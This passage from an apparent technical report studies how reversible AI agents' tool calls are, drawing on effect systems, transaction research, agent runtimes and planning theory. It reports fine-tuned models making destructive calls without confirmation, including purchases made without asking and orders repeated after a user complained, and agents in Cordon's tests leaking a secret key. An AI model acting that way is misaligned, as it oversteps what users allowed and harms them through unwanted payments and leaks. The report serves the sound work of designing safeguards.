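| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a calendar event | Read the affected state first |
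| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and can't be taken back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent. Sometimes this can be inferred from Lucassen's effects without a separate flag. An expression that only reads is idempotent, and so is one that writes without reading, like "set to 0". One that reads and writes the same cells, like "add 10", generally isn't, and neither is one that allocates. This inference works only because a write in MFX replaces the previous value, so it fails for a tool that sends an email, which may read nothing but still sends a second email when called again.

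The last part of the declaration is the footprint, the set of resources that a call may read and write. Resources serve as regions, but their names can include the call's arguments. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, so a call that updates event 12 touches only `event:12`. `find_events` reads `event:*`, which covers all events. A wildcard also replaces any argument that isn't known yet.

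Lucassen ruled out effects that depend on run-time values because a compiler has to decide before the program runs. A gate checks each call as the agent makes it, when the arguments are known, so it can use a more precise description. This doesn't help with `execute_sql`, whose argument is itself a small program that someone would have to analyse.

Two calls conflict, meaning they might interfere, if their footprints show that one writes a resource the other reads or writes. If they don't conflict and the footprints are correct, running them in either order leaves the same state. Lucassen uses the same rule for regions and points out that the absence of a conflict is sufficient but not necessary for the order not to matter. Two "add 10" calls on one account conflict under the rule, although their order makes no difference.

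Suppose the author of the account-closing tools declared these footprints for customer 7:

| Call | Reads | Writes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | `customer:7:*` | Nothing | Read |
| `suspend_account` | Nothing | `customer:7:status` | Write |
| `issue_refund` | `customer:7:card` | `customer:7:balance`, `payments` | Destructive |
| `send_notice` | `customer:7:email` | `sent_mail` | Destructive |
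| `delete_record` | Nothing | `customer:7:*` | Destructive |

These descriptions are better than the hints, which were identical for the suspension and the deletion. The two calls now differ in both effect and footprint. The deletion conflicts with every other call because each reads or writes part of the record, so a scheduler that respects conflicts can't move the deletion earlier.

The suspension, the refund and the notice don't conflict with one another, so the scheduler could run them at the same time. Whether they conflict depends on how finely the author divided the record. If the whole record were a single resource, `customer:7`, the suspension would conflict with both the refund and the notice.

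The table also shows a gap in the rule. The notice tells the customer that the account is closed, but its footprint does not overlap with the suspension's, so the scheduler could send the notice first. If the suspension then failed, the notice would be false. Lucassen describes a related problem in concurrent programs, where the order of two writes to separate cells can matter if another process is reading both. Here, the customer who receives the notice corresponds to that other process.

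EffectWorld uses the declarations to check an agent's work without asking a person or another model to judge it. A program called the verifier replays the calls and tests whether

- the user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call,
- the agent repeated no write that isn't idempotent, and
- the agent read the relevant state before each write.

Kovalenko and Redchych call a sequence of calls that passes all three tests effect-safe.

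The footprints also help a second program, the optimizer, find unnecessary calls, such as a read whose result the agent never uses. On the office test tasks, the optimizer cut deliberately wasteful solutions from an average of 4.52 calls to 2.11. It accepts a shorter version only if a replay reaches the same final state without new errors. This check is weaker than Lucassen's proposition, because a replay tests one recorded sequence from one starting state, while a proof covers every run.

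### Training models to respect effects

Kovalenko and Redchych then tested whether small language models could learn to follow the rules. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on correct solutions to office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. They used none of the shop's tools in training. They gave the model the rules in words, along with each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its declared effects.

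| Tasks | Number | Success before training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of the kinds used in training | 498 | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office tasks including new kinds, with irrelevant tools added | 775 | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Online shop, with tools absent from training | 547 | 74.4% | 82.6% |

On familiar tools, the model learned to follow the effect rules almost perfectly. Before training, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation across the 498 office tasks. Afterwards, violations of all three kinds were close to zero. On the harder office tasks, violations fell from 0.15 per task to 0.004.

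In the shop, however, unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 7 to 24, even though the model completed more tasks with fewer wasted calls. Purchases went particularly badly, and models trained on either of two versions of the data paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. In one example, the model asked before buying an item, but when the simulated user complained about the wording of its answer, it placed the order two more times.

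Three other small models showed the same pattern. Their unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1, 2 and 2 before training to 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Those increases may be partly misleading, because the untrained models hardly acted and so had few chances to act without permission. They completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, and one of them rarely produced a valid tool call. This doesn't explain the increase for Qwen3-4B, which was already completing three-quarters of the tasks before training.

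Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. To test this, they trained another version with the effects written into the tool descriptions and the tools renamed in a third of the EffectWorld examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, and the drop in violations per task was not statistically significant. However, the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the model needed training examples with destructive tools under many more names.

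Other changes to the training involved trade-offs. Training the model on examples of declining when no available tool suited the request made it better at declining, but raised unconfirmed calls in the shop to 64. Training on pairs of good and bad actions reduced unconfirmed calls to 5, but success in the shop fell to 67.1%, compared with 83.7% for a model given the same amount of extra training without the bad examples.

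These results favour putting the check in the handler. All 24 unconfirmed calls were to tools that EffectWorld had declared destructive, so a client that enforced the declarations could have paused them all, whatever the model had learned. The study's models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may well generalise better, but a client can enforce a declaration for a model of any size.

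Correct declarations and a reliable gate still wouldn't catch every mistake. When two contacts had the same first name, one of the trained models invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. When two events had the same title, it deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 tasks. EffectWorld's simulated user approves any proposal it recognises, including one to act on the wrong event, and the verifier then counts the deletion as confirmed. The declarations are about as reliable as they could be, because the people who wrote them also built the tools.

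### Does an effect show whether anyone can undo it?

The three-line program from earlier provides a simple test. Change its last line so that it no longer saves the old balance and only marks that a closure took place:

```
old = get(balance)
set(balance, 0)
set(log, 1)
```

The same derivation applies, and the effect is still {READ *accounts*, WRITE *accounts*, WRITE *audit*}. But after the original program runs, someone can restore the old balance from the log, whereas nobody can restore it after this one. A rule based only on the effect would give the same answer for both programs, so it cannot determine what is reversible.

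Effects are still useful for reversibility. If a program has no ALLOC or WRITE effect and the declarations are correct, there is nothing to undo. If it does write, a sound description of its effects guarantees that nothing that already existed outside the written regions has changed, so a copy of those regions made beforehand is enough to restore the old contents. For `suspend_account`, that means copying one status field. A cautious client that had only `destructiveHint: true` would have to back up everything the tool might reach.

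The copy helps only if somebody can write it back. The company can do that with its own status field, but restoring `sent_mail` doesn't recall the email, and restoring `payments` corrects the company's books without returning the 100 dollars. An author could add a region called *outside* to mark such calls, but the rules can't determine which calls belong there, because that requires a judgement about the world.

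EffectWorld includes that judgement in the effect itself. Kovalenko and Redchych separate write from destructive "by consequence, not by mechanism". An email, for example, would leave much the same footprint if nobody had received it. A single scale lets a gate apply one rule to everything destructive, but it groups together a deletion that a backup might undo, an email that may need an apology, and a payment that the company can recover only if somebody returns it.

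Whether an action "can be corrected later" also depends on circumstances. A reviewer can move a calendar event back only if they know the old time. EffectWorld requires agents to read before writing, which leaves the old time in the conversation. Kovalenko and Redchych introduced the rule to stop agents from making changes based on guesses, but a reviewer could also use what the agent read to repair a mistake.

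The algebraic approach can express this information more naturally. An author could add an equation stating that suspending an active account and then reactivating it is the same as doing nothing. This makes the condition that the account was active explicit, and a tester could check the equation against the real tool. But someone who knows the tool still has to supply the equation, since it doesn't follow from the list of resources that the two calls touch.

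It therefore seems better to record reversibility separately from effects. The two can also change independently. If the company starts making nightly backups, it may be able to restore a record that `delete_record` removes, even though the tool's code and footprint have not changed. Once the last backup containing that record expires, the company can no longer restore it.

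## Undo, compensation and commitment in transaction research

Database researchers have long studied what a system can undo after a failure, and when it no longer can. Their basic unit is the transaction, a group of actions that either commits, which makes all its changes permanent, or aborts, which leaves none of them in place. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, calls this property atomicity and traces the idea of a transaction to contract law, where two parties negotiate and then make a binding deal.

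### The undo log

Suppose the company's database records a refund as one transaction. The transaction lowers the customer's credit from 100 to 0 and raises the total of refunds owed from 500 to 600. If the computer crashed between the two changes, 100 dollars would vanish from the books. A log prevents this:

1. The database notes that the credit was 100 and will be 0, in storage that survives a crash.
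2. It changes the credit to 0.
3. The computer crashes before the second change.
4. After restarting, the database finds log entries for a transaction that never committed. It goes through them from last to first and puts back each old value, so the credit is 100 again.

This is prior-state capture, and the database does it automatically for every change. Because the database carries out the write itself, it can copy whatever was there before without any rules specific to credits.

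The computer may crash again during recovery, so undoing has to be idempotent. Gray calls such an undo "restartable". The usual solution is a version number on each piece of data, which shows whether the system has already undone a change.

The log isn't enough if other transactions can see a transaction's changes before it commits. A second transaction might read the new credit of 0, close the account because of it and commit, just before the first aborts. Undoing the first would then leave the account closed for a reason that no longer holds. Databases therefore hide a transaction's changes until it commits, typically by locking the data. A payment service or mail server is unlikely to do this for an outside agent's changes.

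### Gray's three classes of action

Some actions need no undoing, and others allow none. Gray divides them into three classes:

| Class | Rule | Gray's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The system need not undo it | Writing to a temporary file |
| Protected | The system can and must undo it if the transaction aborts | Ordinary database operations |
| Real | Nobody can undo it | Operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings |

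Gray illustrates the difference with the story of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string in the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo his entrance, but not his killing of the Minotaur.

A transaction can still include real actions if the system defers them. The system logs each action as a task and carries it out only after the transaction commits. It numbers the tasks so that it can discard duplicates when it restarts after a crash.

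Deferring a real action until the transaction can no longer abort ensures that a failed transaction never dispenses cash, but it doesn't make the action reversible. If an agent picks the wrong customer and every step succeeds, the system still commits the transaction and then carries out the deferred actions.

Gray also classes the commit as a real action. Once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can correct it. For example, an employer who has underpaid somebody makes a second payment. Gray calls the correcting transaction a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an entry but add a new one to correct it.

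Gray saw that this model doesn't work for a travel agent, who books flights, cars and hotels with different companies. Each booking is a complete transaction for that company, so the travel agent can't abort it and has to cancel it instead. Gray proposed that each booking should return the name and parameters of its compensating transaction for the travel agent's system to log. As a last resort, the compensating transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

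Such a trip can also take weeks to arrange. Locks held for weeks would block everyone else, and Gray notes that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever, increase with the fourth power of a transaction's size. Gray favoured releasing the locks between steps and accepting that others would see unfinished work.

### Sagas

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned this into a general method. A saga is a long transaction that a programmer can write as a sequence of shorter ones, T1 to Tn. Each subtransaction is atomic and commits as soon as it finishes. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step, C1 to Cn.

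The system guarantees that it will either run the whole sequence T1, T2, …, Tn or run the steps up to some Tj and then compensate for them in reverse order, giving the sequence T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

Suppose the company wrote its account closure as a saga with four steps: suspend the account (T1), pay the refund (T2), send the notice (T3) and delete the record (T4). The deletion fails because the legal department has blocked it.

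1. T1, T2 and T3 have already committed. The customer has the money and the email.
2. The database undoes any partial work by T4 with its own log, so C4 doesn't run.
3. C3 sends a second email, saying that the account is still open.
4. C2 charges the customer's card 100 dollars.
5. C1 reactivates the account.

Garcia-Molina and Salem write that compensating transactions "amend" a partial execution, a more accurate word than "undo". In this case the customer ends up with an open account, two contradictory emails and two entries on a card statement.

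The guarantee also assumes that every compensation exists and eventually succeeds. C2 may fail because the bank may refuse the charge. If C2 fails, the system can neither finish the saga nor return to the start.

### When compensation leaves no trace

Other people may act on a step's result before anyone compensates for the step. Henry Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz analysed this situation in 1990 by comparing the final state with the state that the other transactions would have produced if the original transaction had never run.

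In the notation used earlier, let *t* be the original transaction, *c* its compensation and *d* the combined effect of the transactions that used *t*'s result in the meantime. The final state is *c*(*d*(*t*(*s*))), and the state without the original transaction would have been *d*(*s*). Two conditions are enough to make these equal:

- The compensation works when nothing comes in between, so *c*(*t*(*s*)) = *s*.
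- The compensation commutes with what the others did, so *c*(*d*(*x*)) = *d*(*c*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

The second condition lets us swap *c* and *d*, which turns *c*(*d*(*t*(*s*))) into *d*(*c*(*t*(*s*))). By the first condition, that equals *d*(*s*).

Suppose an agent mistakenly adds 100 dollars to an account that already held 100:

| What happens next | Compensation | Final balance | Balance without the mistake |
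|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Subtract 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The customer deposits 50 | Subtract 100 | 150 | 150 |
| The customer deposits 50 | Restore the saved balance of 100 | 100 | 150 |
| The bank pays 10% interest | Subtract 100 | 120 | 110 |
| The customer withdraws 150, which the bank allows only if the balance covers it | Subtract 100 | −50 | 100 |

The third row shows how prior-state capture can fail. Restoring the saved balance works if nobody else has changed the account, but here it erases a deposit. Subtracting 100 keeps the deposit because addition and subtraction commute. Gray describes the same trick of logging the amount of a change instead of the old and new values, and adds that "no one knows how far this trick can be generalized".

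In the last two rows, no method based only on the agent's own action gives the right balance. The interest and the withdrawal both depended on the mistaken credit, so somebody would have to correct them too.

Korth and colleagues also define weaker forms of correctness that let the two states differ in ways the application's designer accepts. For example, a bank might let the customer keep the extra 10 dollars of interest. These definitions formalize what "compensable" means for a tool call, and they require someone to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

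The suspension step in the account closure fails the strict test as soon as the customer tries to use the account. The company refuses any order a shop places while its account is suspended, and reactivating the account restores its status but doesn't place the refused order. The same call is therefore exactly reversible at night, when nobody is ordering, but only compensable during the day.

### Compensable, retriable and pivot steps

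In the early 1990s, Sharad Mehrotra and colleagues studied multidatabase systems, in which one transaction spans several databases with separate owners. An owner may refuse to keep data locked while the other databases finish, so each step has to commit separately. This is close to the position of an agent whose tools belong to different companies. The researchers distinguish three kinds of step:

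- A compensable step has a compensating transaction that can semantically undo it after it commits.
- A retriable step will eventually succeed if the system repeats it often enough.
- A pivot is neither compensable nor retriable.

A step can be both compensable and retriable. Until the pivot step commits, the system can still recover by compensating for every completed step. Afterwards, it has to finish the remaining steps, which limits the order in which steps can safely run.

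A retriable step is not necessarily idempotent, because it can still do harm if it succeeds twice. The database researchers could treat the two properties separately because a failed step in a database has no lasting effect. A tool call that times out may still have taken effect, so a client that retries it needs the call to be both retriable and idempotent.

The five account-closing calls fit these classes as follows:

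| Call | Gray's class | Compensable? | Retriable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | Needs no log entry, as it changes nothing | Yes, with nothing to do | Yes |
| `suspend_account` | Protected | Yes, by restoring the old status | Yes |
| `issue_refund` | Real, unless the payment service offers a reversal | Only if the company may take the money back | No, as the customer may have cancelled the card |
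| `send_notice` | Real | Only if an apology is good enough | Yes, if handing the email to a mail server counts as success |
| `delete_record` | Protected until it commits | Only if somebody has kept a copy | Yes, unless something such as a legal block forbids it |

The refund is the pivot, but that depends on the company's contracts, not on the tool's code. If the payment service let the company cancel a refund within an hour, the call would be compensable for that hour and a pivot afterwards.

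If the customer's email address no longer works and the company requires the notice to be delivered, the notice isn't retriable either, and the closure has two pivots. No order then guarantees a clean outcome, because whichever pivot runs second might fail after the first has succeeded.

### What a database knows and an agent runtime doesn't

A serious objection to applying all this to agents is that an agent runtime, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, lacks information about what those calls do. A database has this information because it carries out its operations itself. The runtime receives only a name and some arguments, so it can't determine whether `cancel_order` reverses `place_order`, or at what cost, unless somebody supplies that information.

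Databases have a milder version of this problem. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, describes a protocol that lets programmers add new types of recoverable operation to an experimental database. According to Gray, whoever defines a new type must supply the procedure for undoing its operations. That programmer also writes the operations, so they can test each one together with its undo.

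Gray didn't expect writing compensations to be a major burden, because most applications already had them. That is plausible for airlines, which have to cancel bookings every day, but less so for the tens of thousands of tools that agents can now call, many of which have no matching tool to undo their effects.

Four recent runtimes get the missing knowledge from different people. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the saga almost unchanged. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a log and a recovery manager to existing agents. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follow Gray in deferring actions they can't undo.

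| Runtime | Who declares how to undo a call | What waits until commit | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | The workflow's designer or a language model | Nothing | Whether plans still met their constraints after a disruption |
| RAC | The agent's developer, the tool's author or a language model | Nothing | Task success, time and cost when tools fail |
| Atomix | Whoever writes an adapter for the tool | Irreversible calls, and changes that are easy to postpone | Recovery from faults, leaked emails and conflicts between agents |
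| Cordon | Nobody, for local files; the integrator declares each tool's reads, writes and outside effects | All local changes and outside effects | Policy violations, rollback and running time |

### Running first and compensating later

SagaLLM separates planning from acting. For a trip to Germany, language models draw up an itinerary and the user approves it. The system then makes five bookings in sequence, each with a compensation. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones and sends an error report back to the planning stage.

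Chang and Geng require a failed workflow to return to its original state. Their own compensations don't achieve this, because cancelling a flight comes "with applicable fees" and the hotel and railway apply their own policies. In this report's terms, the bookings are compensable but not exactly reversible.

The experiments provide little evidence about compensation. In March 2025 Chang and Geng gave four language models scheduling puzzles about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, then announced a disruption. After a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, DeepSeek R1 planned for a driver to leave for the airport at about that time, even though the driver had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. SagaLLM is designed to prevent such errors by keeping a permanent record of completed actions outside the model. The evidence consists of example schedules, with no success rates, and the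 puzzles involved no real bookings to cancel.

RAC also lets every call run immediately, and it records each one in a log. When a call fails, RAC

1. retries it, if the error looks temporary,
2. asks a language model for an alternative tool, and
3. if that fails too, runs the compensations for all completed calls in reverse order.

It then adds a report of the rollback to the agent's conversation, so the agent does not return to a saved conversation without knowing what its earlier calls did.

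To run a compensation, RAC needs the name of the tool to call and the arguments to pass to it. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires the confirmation number that the booking returned. An agent's developer can pair a tool with its compensating tool in the agent's settings. A tool's author can also do this with an extra MCP annotation, `x-compensation-tool`, which names another tool on the same server. The annotation supplies some of the information about compensation that Trofimov and Novikov found missing from the four hints, but not the fee, the deadline or the permission that a cancellation requires. When nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

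Perera and colleagues relied on the language model for most of their experiments. In their most direct test of compensation, an agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking is set up to fail every time, so the agent must cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, neither RAC nor SagaLLM succeeded in any of three runs. There are too few runs to rank the methods, but the results suggest that a better model alone doesn't solve the problem.

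The other results are mixed. On a benchmark of telephone support tasks, RAC fully completed 99% and SagaLLM 2%. But the benchmark counts both as successful on nearly every task, because it also accepts handing the customer to a person. RAC used about 75% more tokens than SagaLLM on these tasks, but far fewer on planning problems.

In one scheduling task that had no solution, SagaLLM kept replanning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations when Perera and colleagues removed its limits. These used only computing time in the simulation, but with real hotels, many of them could have carried a cancellation fee. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SagaLLM because its published code didn't work for the researchers and they had to repair it.

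### Holding effects back until commit

Atomix sorts calls into three main classes and treats each differently:

| Class | When the call runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | At commit | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a transfer | At commit | Atomix discards it |

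A short program called an adapter sits between the agent and each tool. It declares the call's class, its footprint and any compensation. The tools don't have to change. Each adapter in the prototype has about 17 lines of declarations.

Atomix also handles several agents working on the same data. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that fixes its place in the order. Each resource *r* has a counter, *frontier*(*r*), which reaches *e* only once every lower-numbered transaction that touches *r* has finished. *T* may commit only when *frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource in its footprint. If an earlier transaction has changed something since *T* read it, *T* aborts and tries again.

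In a test where four agents tried to cancel and modify the same orders, this prevented all conflicting changes, compared with about five per run without transactions. Locking the whole workflow was just as safe, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested deferral with 500 transactions that included an email and then aborted for reasons ranging from a failed tool to an abandoned alternative plan.

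| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 of 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 of 500 |
| No transactions | 500 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in transactions that were supposed to commit. Two other methods that hold emails back leaked none either, so the benefit comes from deferral rather than anything specific to Atomix. These results strongly support Gray's rule about real actions, at least when someone has correctly identified those actions.

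Deferral matters less for recovering from ordinary faults. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in a simulated shop, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover side effects, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint and 2 for saga-style compensation. Atomix's lead over compensation was larger when a tool had acted but its reply was lost than when the system delivered a call twice.

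Holding a call back also has a drawback, because the agent receives only an acknowledgement that the call is queued, not its result. If the email sent by `send_notice` has to include the payment reference that `issue_refund` returns, the agent can't write the email until the refund has gone through, so the two calls can't be in the same transaction.

Holding back some calls and not others can also change their order. Suppose a developer classes `delete_record` as reversible in its adapter because the company keeps backups. Atomix would then delete the record immediately and pay the refund at commit, although the agent asked for the refund first. If the refund tool looks up the card number in the record, it will find nothing. The commit rule doesn't prevent this because it covers conflicts between transactions, not within one.

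Atomix also cannot make two irreversible calls succeed or fail together. It releases them one at a time, so the refund may go through and the notice may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no runtime can avoid this unless the tools support a shared commit.

Cordon defers more than Atomix. It applies an agent's changes to a shadow copy of the files, where the agent sees them as though they were real. This shadow copy is the simulated state that a handler has to maintain. Messages and other external effects wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together, then commits or discards it.

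The joint check can catch problems that checking each call separately would miss. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they could leak the key. Cordon tracks which earlier results each result came from, so it can stop the message before it is sent.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each contained a risk of this kind. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the checks work, but not how often they would help in practice. On ordinary tasks, success rates were about the same with and without Cordon. Approving every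 request raised the average time per risky workflow from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

The rollback tests are more relevant to reversibility. In each trial, an agent made a bad change to some files, the system tried to undo it, and a check tested whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. Restoring files with Git, the version control program, passed none, because Git left behind files that it wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup passed 12 and failed when the agent had changed file permissions. So even in software engineering, where undoing mistakes is comparatively easy, an overseer has to know what the saved copy includes.

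### The cost of a wrong declaration

Atomix provides the best measurements of what happens when somebody tells a runtime the wrong thing. Mohammadi and colleagues put errors into the adapters on purpose and ran 200 trials with each:

| Error in the adapter | Conflicting changes | Irreversible effects leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Footprint too broad | 0 | 0 |
| Footprint too narrow | 66 | 0 |
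| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| Missing compensation | 0 | 35 |

Only the overly broad footprint did no harm beyond making agents wait more. An author who is unsure should therefore declare more than the tool probably touches. As in EffectWorld, correct declarations didn't catch errors of judgement. When the researchers submitted 22 transactions that were technically sound but made no sense for the application, Atomix committed all of them until the researchers added a separate check.

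When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it takes the less cautious approach and assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. The printing can't be undone, and an error every time an agent used the command would be a nuisance. But the same rule applies to a tool that sends email. If nobody has declared a compensation for `send_notice` and the language model finds none, a rollback will skip the email as if it had never been sent.

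A missing compensation can mean either that a tool has no effect to undo or that nobody can undo its effect. A declaration could easily distinguish the two cases. For example, RAC might skip tools that a trusted author has labelled read-only and report to a person every other tool that lacks a compensation.

Cordon rejects tools that can't declare their effects, or records their use as a violation. For local files it depends much less on declarations, because it runs commands in a sandbox and observes which files they create, change or delete. In one test, a helper command that looked routine added data to a sensitive configuration file, and Cordon blocked the change. The objection that runtimes lack information about what their operations do is therefore weakest for files on a machine the runtime controls. It applies fully to a payment service or customer database run by someone else, where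 the runtime can observe only the request and the reply.

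## When an action counts as reversible

An action is exactly reversible if someone with the means and authority can fully restore the earlier state. This depends partly on what the action does to different starting states. In the notation used earlier, a call *a* has an inverse if a single call *b* gives *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *s* for every state *s*.

A call *a* has no inverse if it ever turns two different states into the same state, because an inverse *b* would have to turn that one state back into both of the earlier ones. For example, "set to 0" turns every possible balance into 0, whereas "add 10" keeps different balances different.

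An overseer needs an inverse that somebody can run, and a call may lack one even if it never turns two different states into the same state. For example, encryption never makes two different files identical, so a matching decryption always exists mathematically, but nobody can perform it if the agent loses the key.

Prior-state capture solves the merging problem by making a saved copy part of the state. A call with capture turns (*s*, *m*) into (*a*(*s*), *s*), where *m* is whatever the backup storage held before the call. After "set to 0", an account that held 100 becomes (0, 100) and one that held 250 becomes (0, 250). These results differ, so a restore tool can copy the saved balance back. The copy stays in storage afterward, so the restoration is exact only if the overseer doesn't count the backup storage as part of the state that matters.

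### One undo for every state, or one for each

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, have defined reversibility more carefully. They care about it because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end from which the goal is out of reach. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, describe a state as a list of variables with values. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects. They distinguish two properties:

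- An action is universally reversible if, from every state in which it can run, some sequence of available actions leads back to that state. The sequence may differ from state to state.
- It is universally *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence works for all of those states.

"Set to 0" has the first property if the agent also has a tool that sets a balance to any number. The correct undo is "set to 100" if the account held 100 and "set to 250" if it held 250. The definition requires only that the correct sequence exist, but no one can identify it from a balance of 0 alone. Prior-state capture solves this by recording the balance before the action.

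Chrpa and colleagues give the example of a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving back through C undoes the move, whatever the truck is carrying. If no route leads back to A, the move is irreversible in every state. If a truck can enter a location only when no other truck is there, the route through C undoes the move only while C is free.

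They prove a rule for actions whose preconditions mention every variable they change. Such an action has one undo for all states exactly when some undo involves only the variables in those preconditions. The preconditions fix the earlier values of these variables, so it is clear what to restore. An undo that involves any other variable will fail for at least one of that variable's values.

A tool can be designed so that the client doesn't need to save the earlier state. If `suspend_account` returned an error unless the account was active, the client would know from a successful reply that the account had been active, and reactivating it would always restore its earlier status. The version in the running example accepts any account, so the client has to read and save the status first.

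Checking reversibility by computer is hard, even with a complete description of every action. The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give about a billion states. In the standard setting the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) showed that even when the undo is limited to a moderate length, checking reversibility is harder than planning under the same limit. The paper therefore proposed algorithms that find an undo for some states and may miss others.

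Tool calls take arguments. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (July 2026), Morak, Chrpa and colleagues show that reversibility is undecidable in general for actions with arguments, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether such an action is reversible. The problem becomes decidable if the set of objects is fixed, though solving it may take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the description. Looking for one undo that works everywhere is easier, and brings the problem back to PSPACE.

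These worst cases probably matter little for tool calls, since most useful undos take only one or two steps. The bigger obstacle is that planners start with a complete list of preconditions and effects, which MCP tools don't provide. The approach can work where someone has written such a list. Morak and colleagues cite earlier research that used planning to tell cloud server administrators which operations they could undo.

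### What reversibility depends on

The planning definitions already make reversibility depend on the state and on the available actions. For an agent's tool calls, at least five conditions matter:

| Condition | Someone can restore the earlier state | Nobody can, or not this way |
|---|---|---|
| State | `suspend_account` runs on an active account | It runs on an account whose earlier status nobody recorded |
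| Arguments | `execute_sql` adds one row | `execute_sql` deletes a table that has no backup |
| Time window | The last backup with the record is five days old, and the company keeps backups for six | The backup is seven days old |
| Authority | An administrator may write to the database | The agent's own login may only read it |
| Later writers | Nobody has edited the file since the agent did | A colleague has edited the same line |

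Describing a tool as reversible leaves out most of the necessary details. A full statement has to specify the call's arguments, the state in which the call is made, who can reverse it exactly, and until when, as well as the condition that nobody else changes the same data.

The time window for undoing an action is often easy to look up. The cloud hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its documentation page *Backups*. Undoing a mistake can also remove other ways to recover. Restoring a Postgres database backup on Railway removes any newer backups, so a customer who picks one that is too old may be unable to try a later one.

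### Idempotence, inverses and three neighbouring properties

Several other properties are easy to confuse with having an inverse. The next table compares six calls. A call is deterministic if it always produces the same result from the same state. The last column shows when the effect is released, meaning when it can first reach other people or systems.

| Call | Idempotent? | One inverse for every state? | Commutes with "add 10"? | Deterministic? | Released |
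|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to a balance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | At once |
| Double the balance | No | Yes | No | Yes | At once |
| Set the balance to 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes | At once |
| Add a random amount and report it | No | No, but the caller can subtract the reported amount | Yes | No | At once |
| Send an email now | No | No | Yes | Yes | At once |
| Schedule an email for 9 am tomorrow | No | Yes, until 9 am | Yes | Yes | At 9 am |

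These rows can't be ranked on a single scale from safe to dangerous. "Set to 0" is the only call that is harmless to repeat, but it destroys information. "Add 10" and "double" differ only in whether they commute with another addition, which matters when someone else changes the balance before the undo. If an agent doubles a balance of 100 by mistake and the customer then deposits 10, halving the result gives 105 instead of 110. The two emails differ in when they go out, which alone determines whether the sender can still cancel.

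A call doesn't have to be predictable to be reversible, and a predictable call isn't always reversible. The random addition is easy to undo as long as the call returns the number it added, while "set to 0" has no inverse even though its result is always the same.

An idempotent call, meaning one that is safe to repeat, can have an inverse only if it changes nothing. If *a* is idempotent, then *a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*) for every state *s*. If *b* is the inverse of *a*, applying *b* to both sides gives *a*(*s*) = *s*. An idempotent call that does change something must therefore map different states to the same state, so undoing it requires some knowledge of the earlier state.

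After a client retries `issue_refund` with the same idempotency key, there is only one refund, whether the first attempt or the second issued it. To undo only the second attempt, the client needs the service to report whether that attempt issued the refund.

### The cost of changing one's mind

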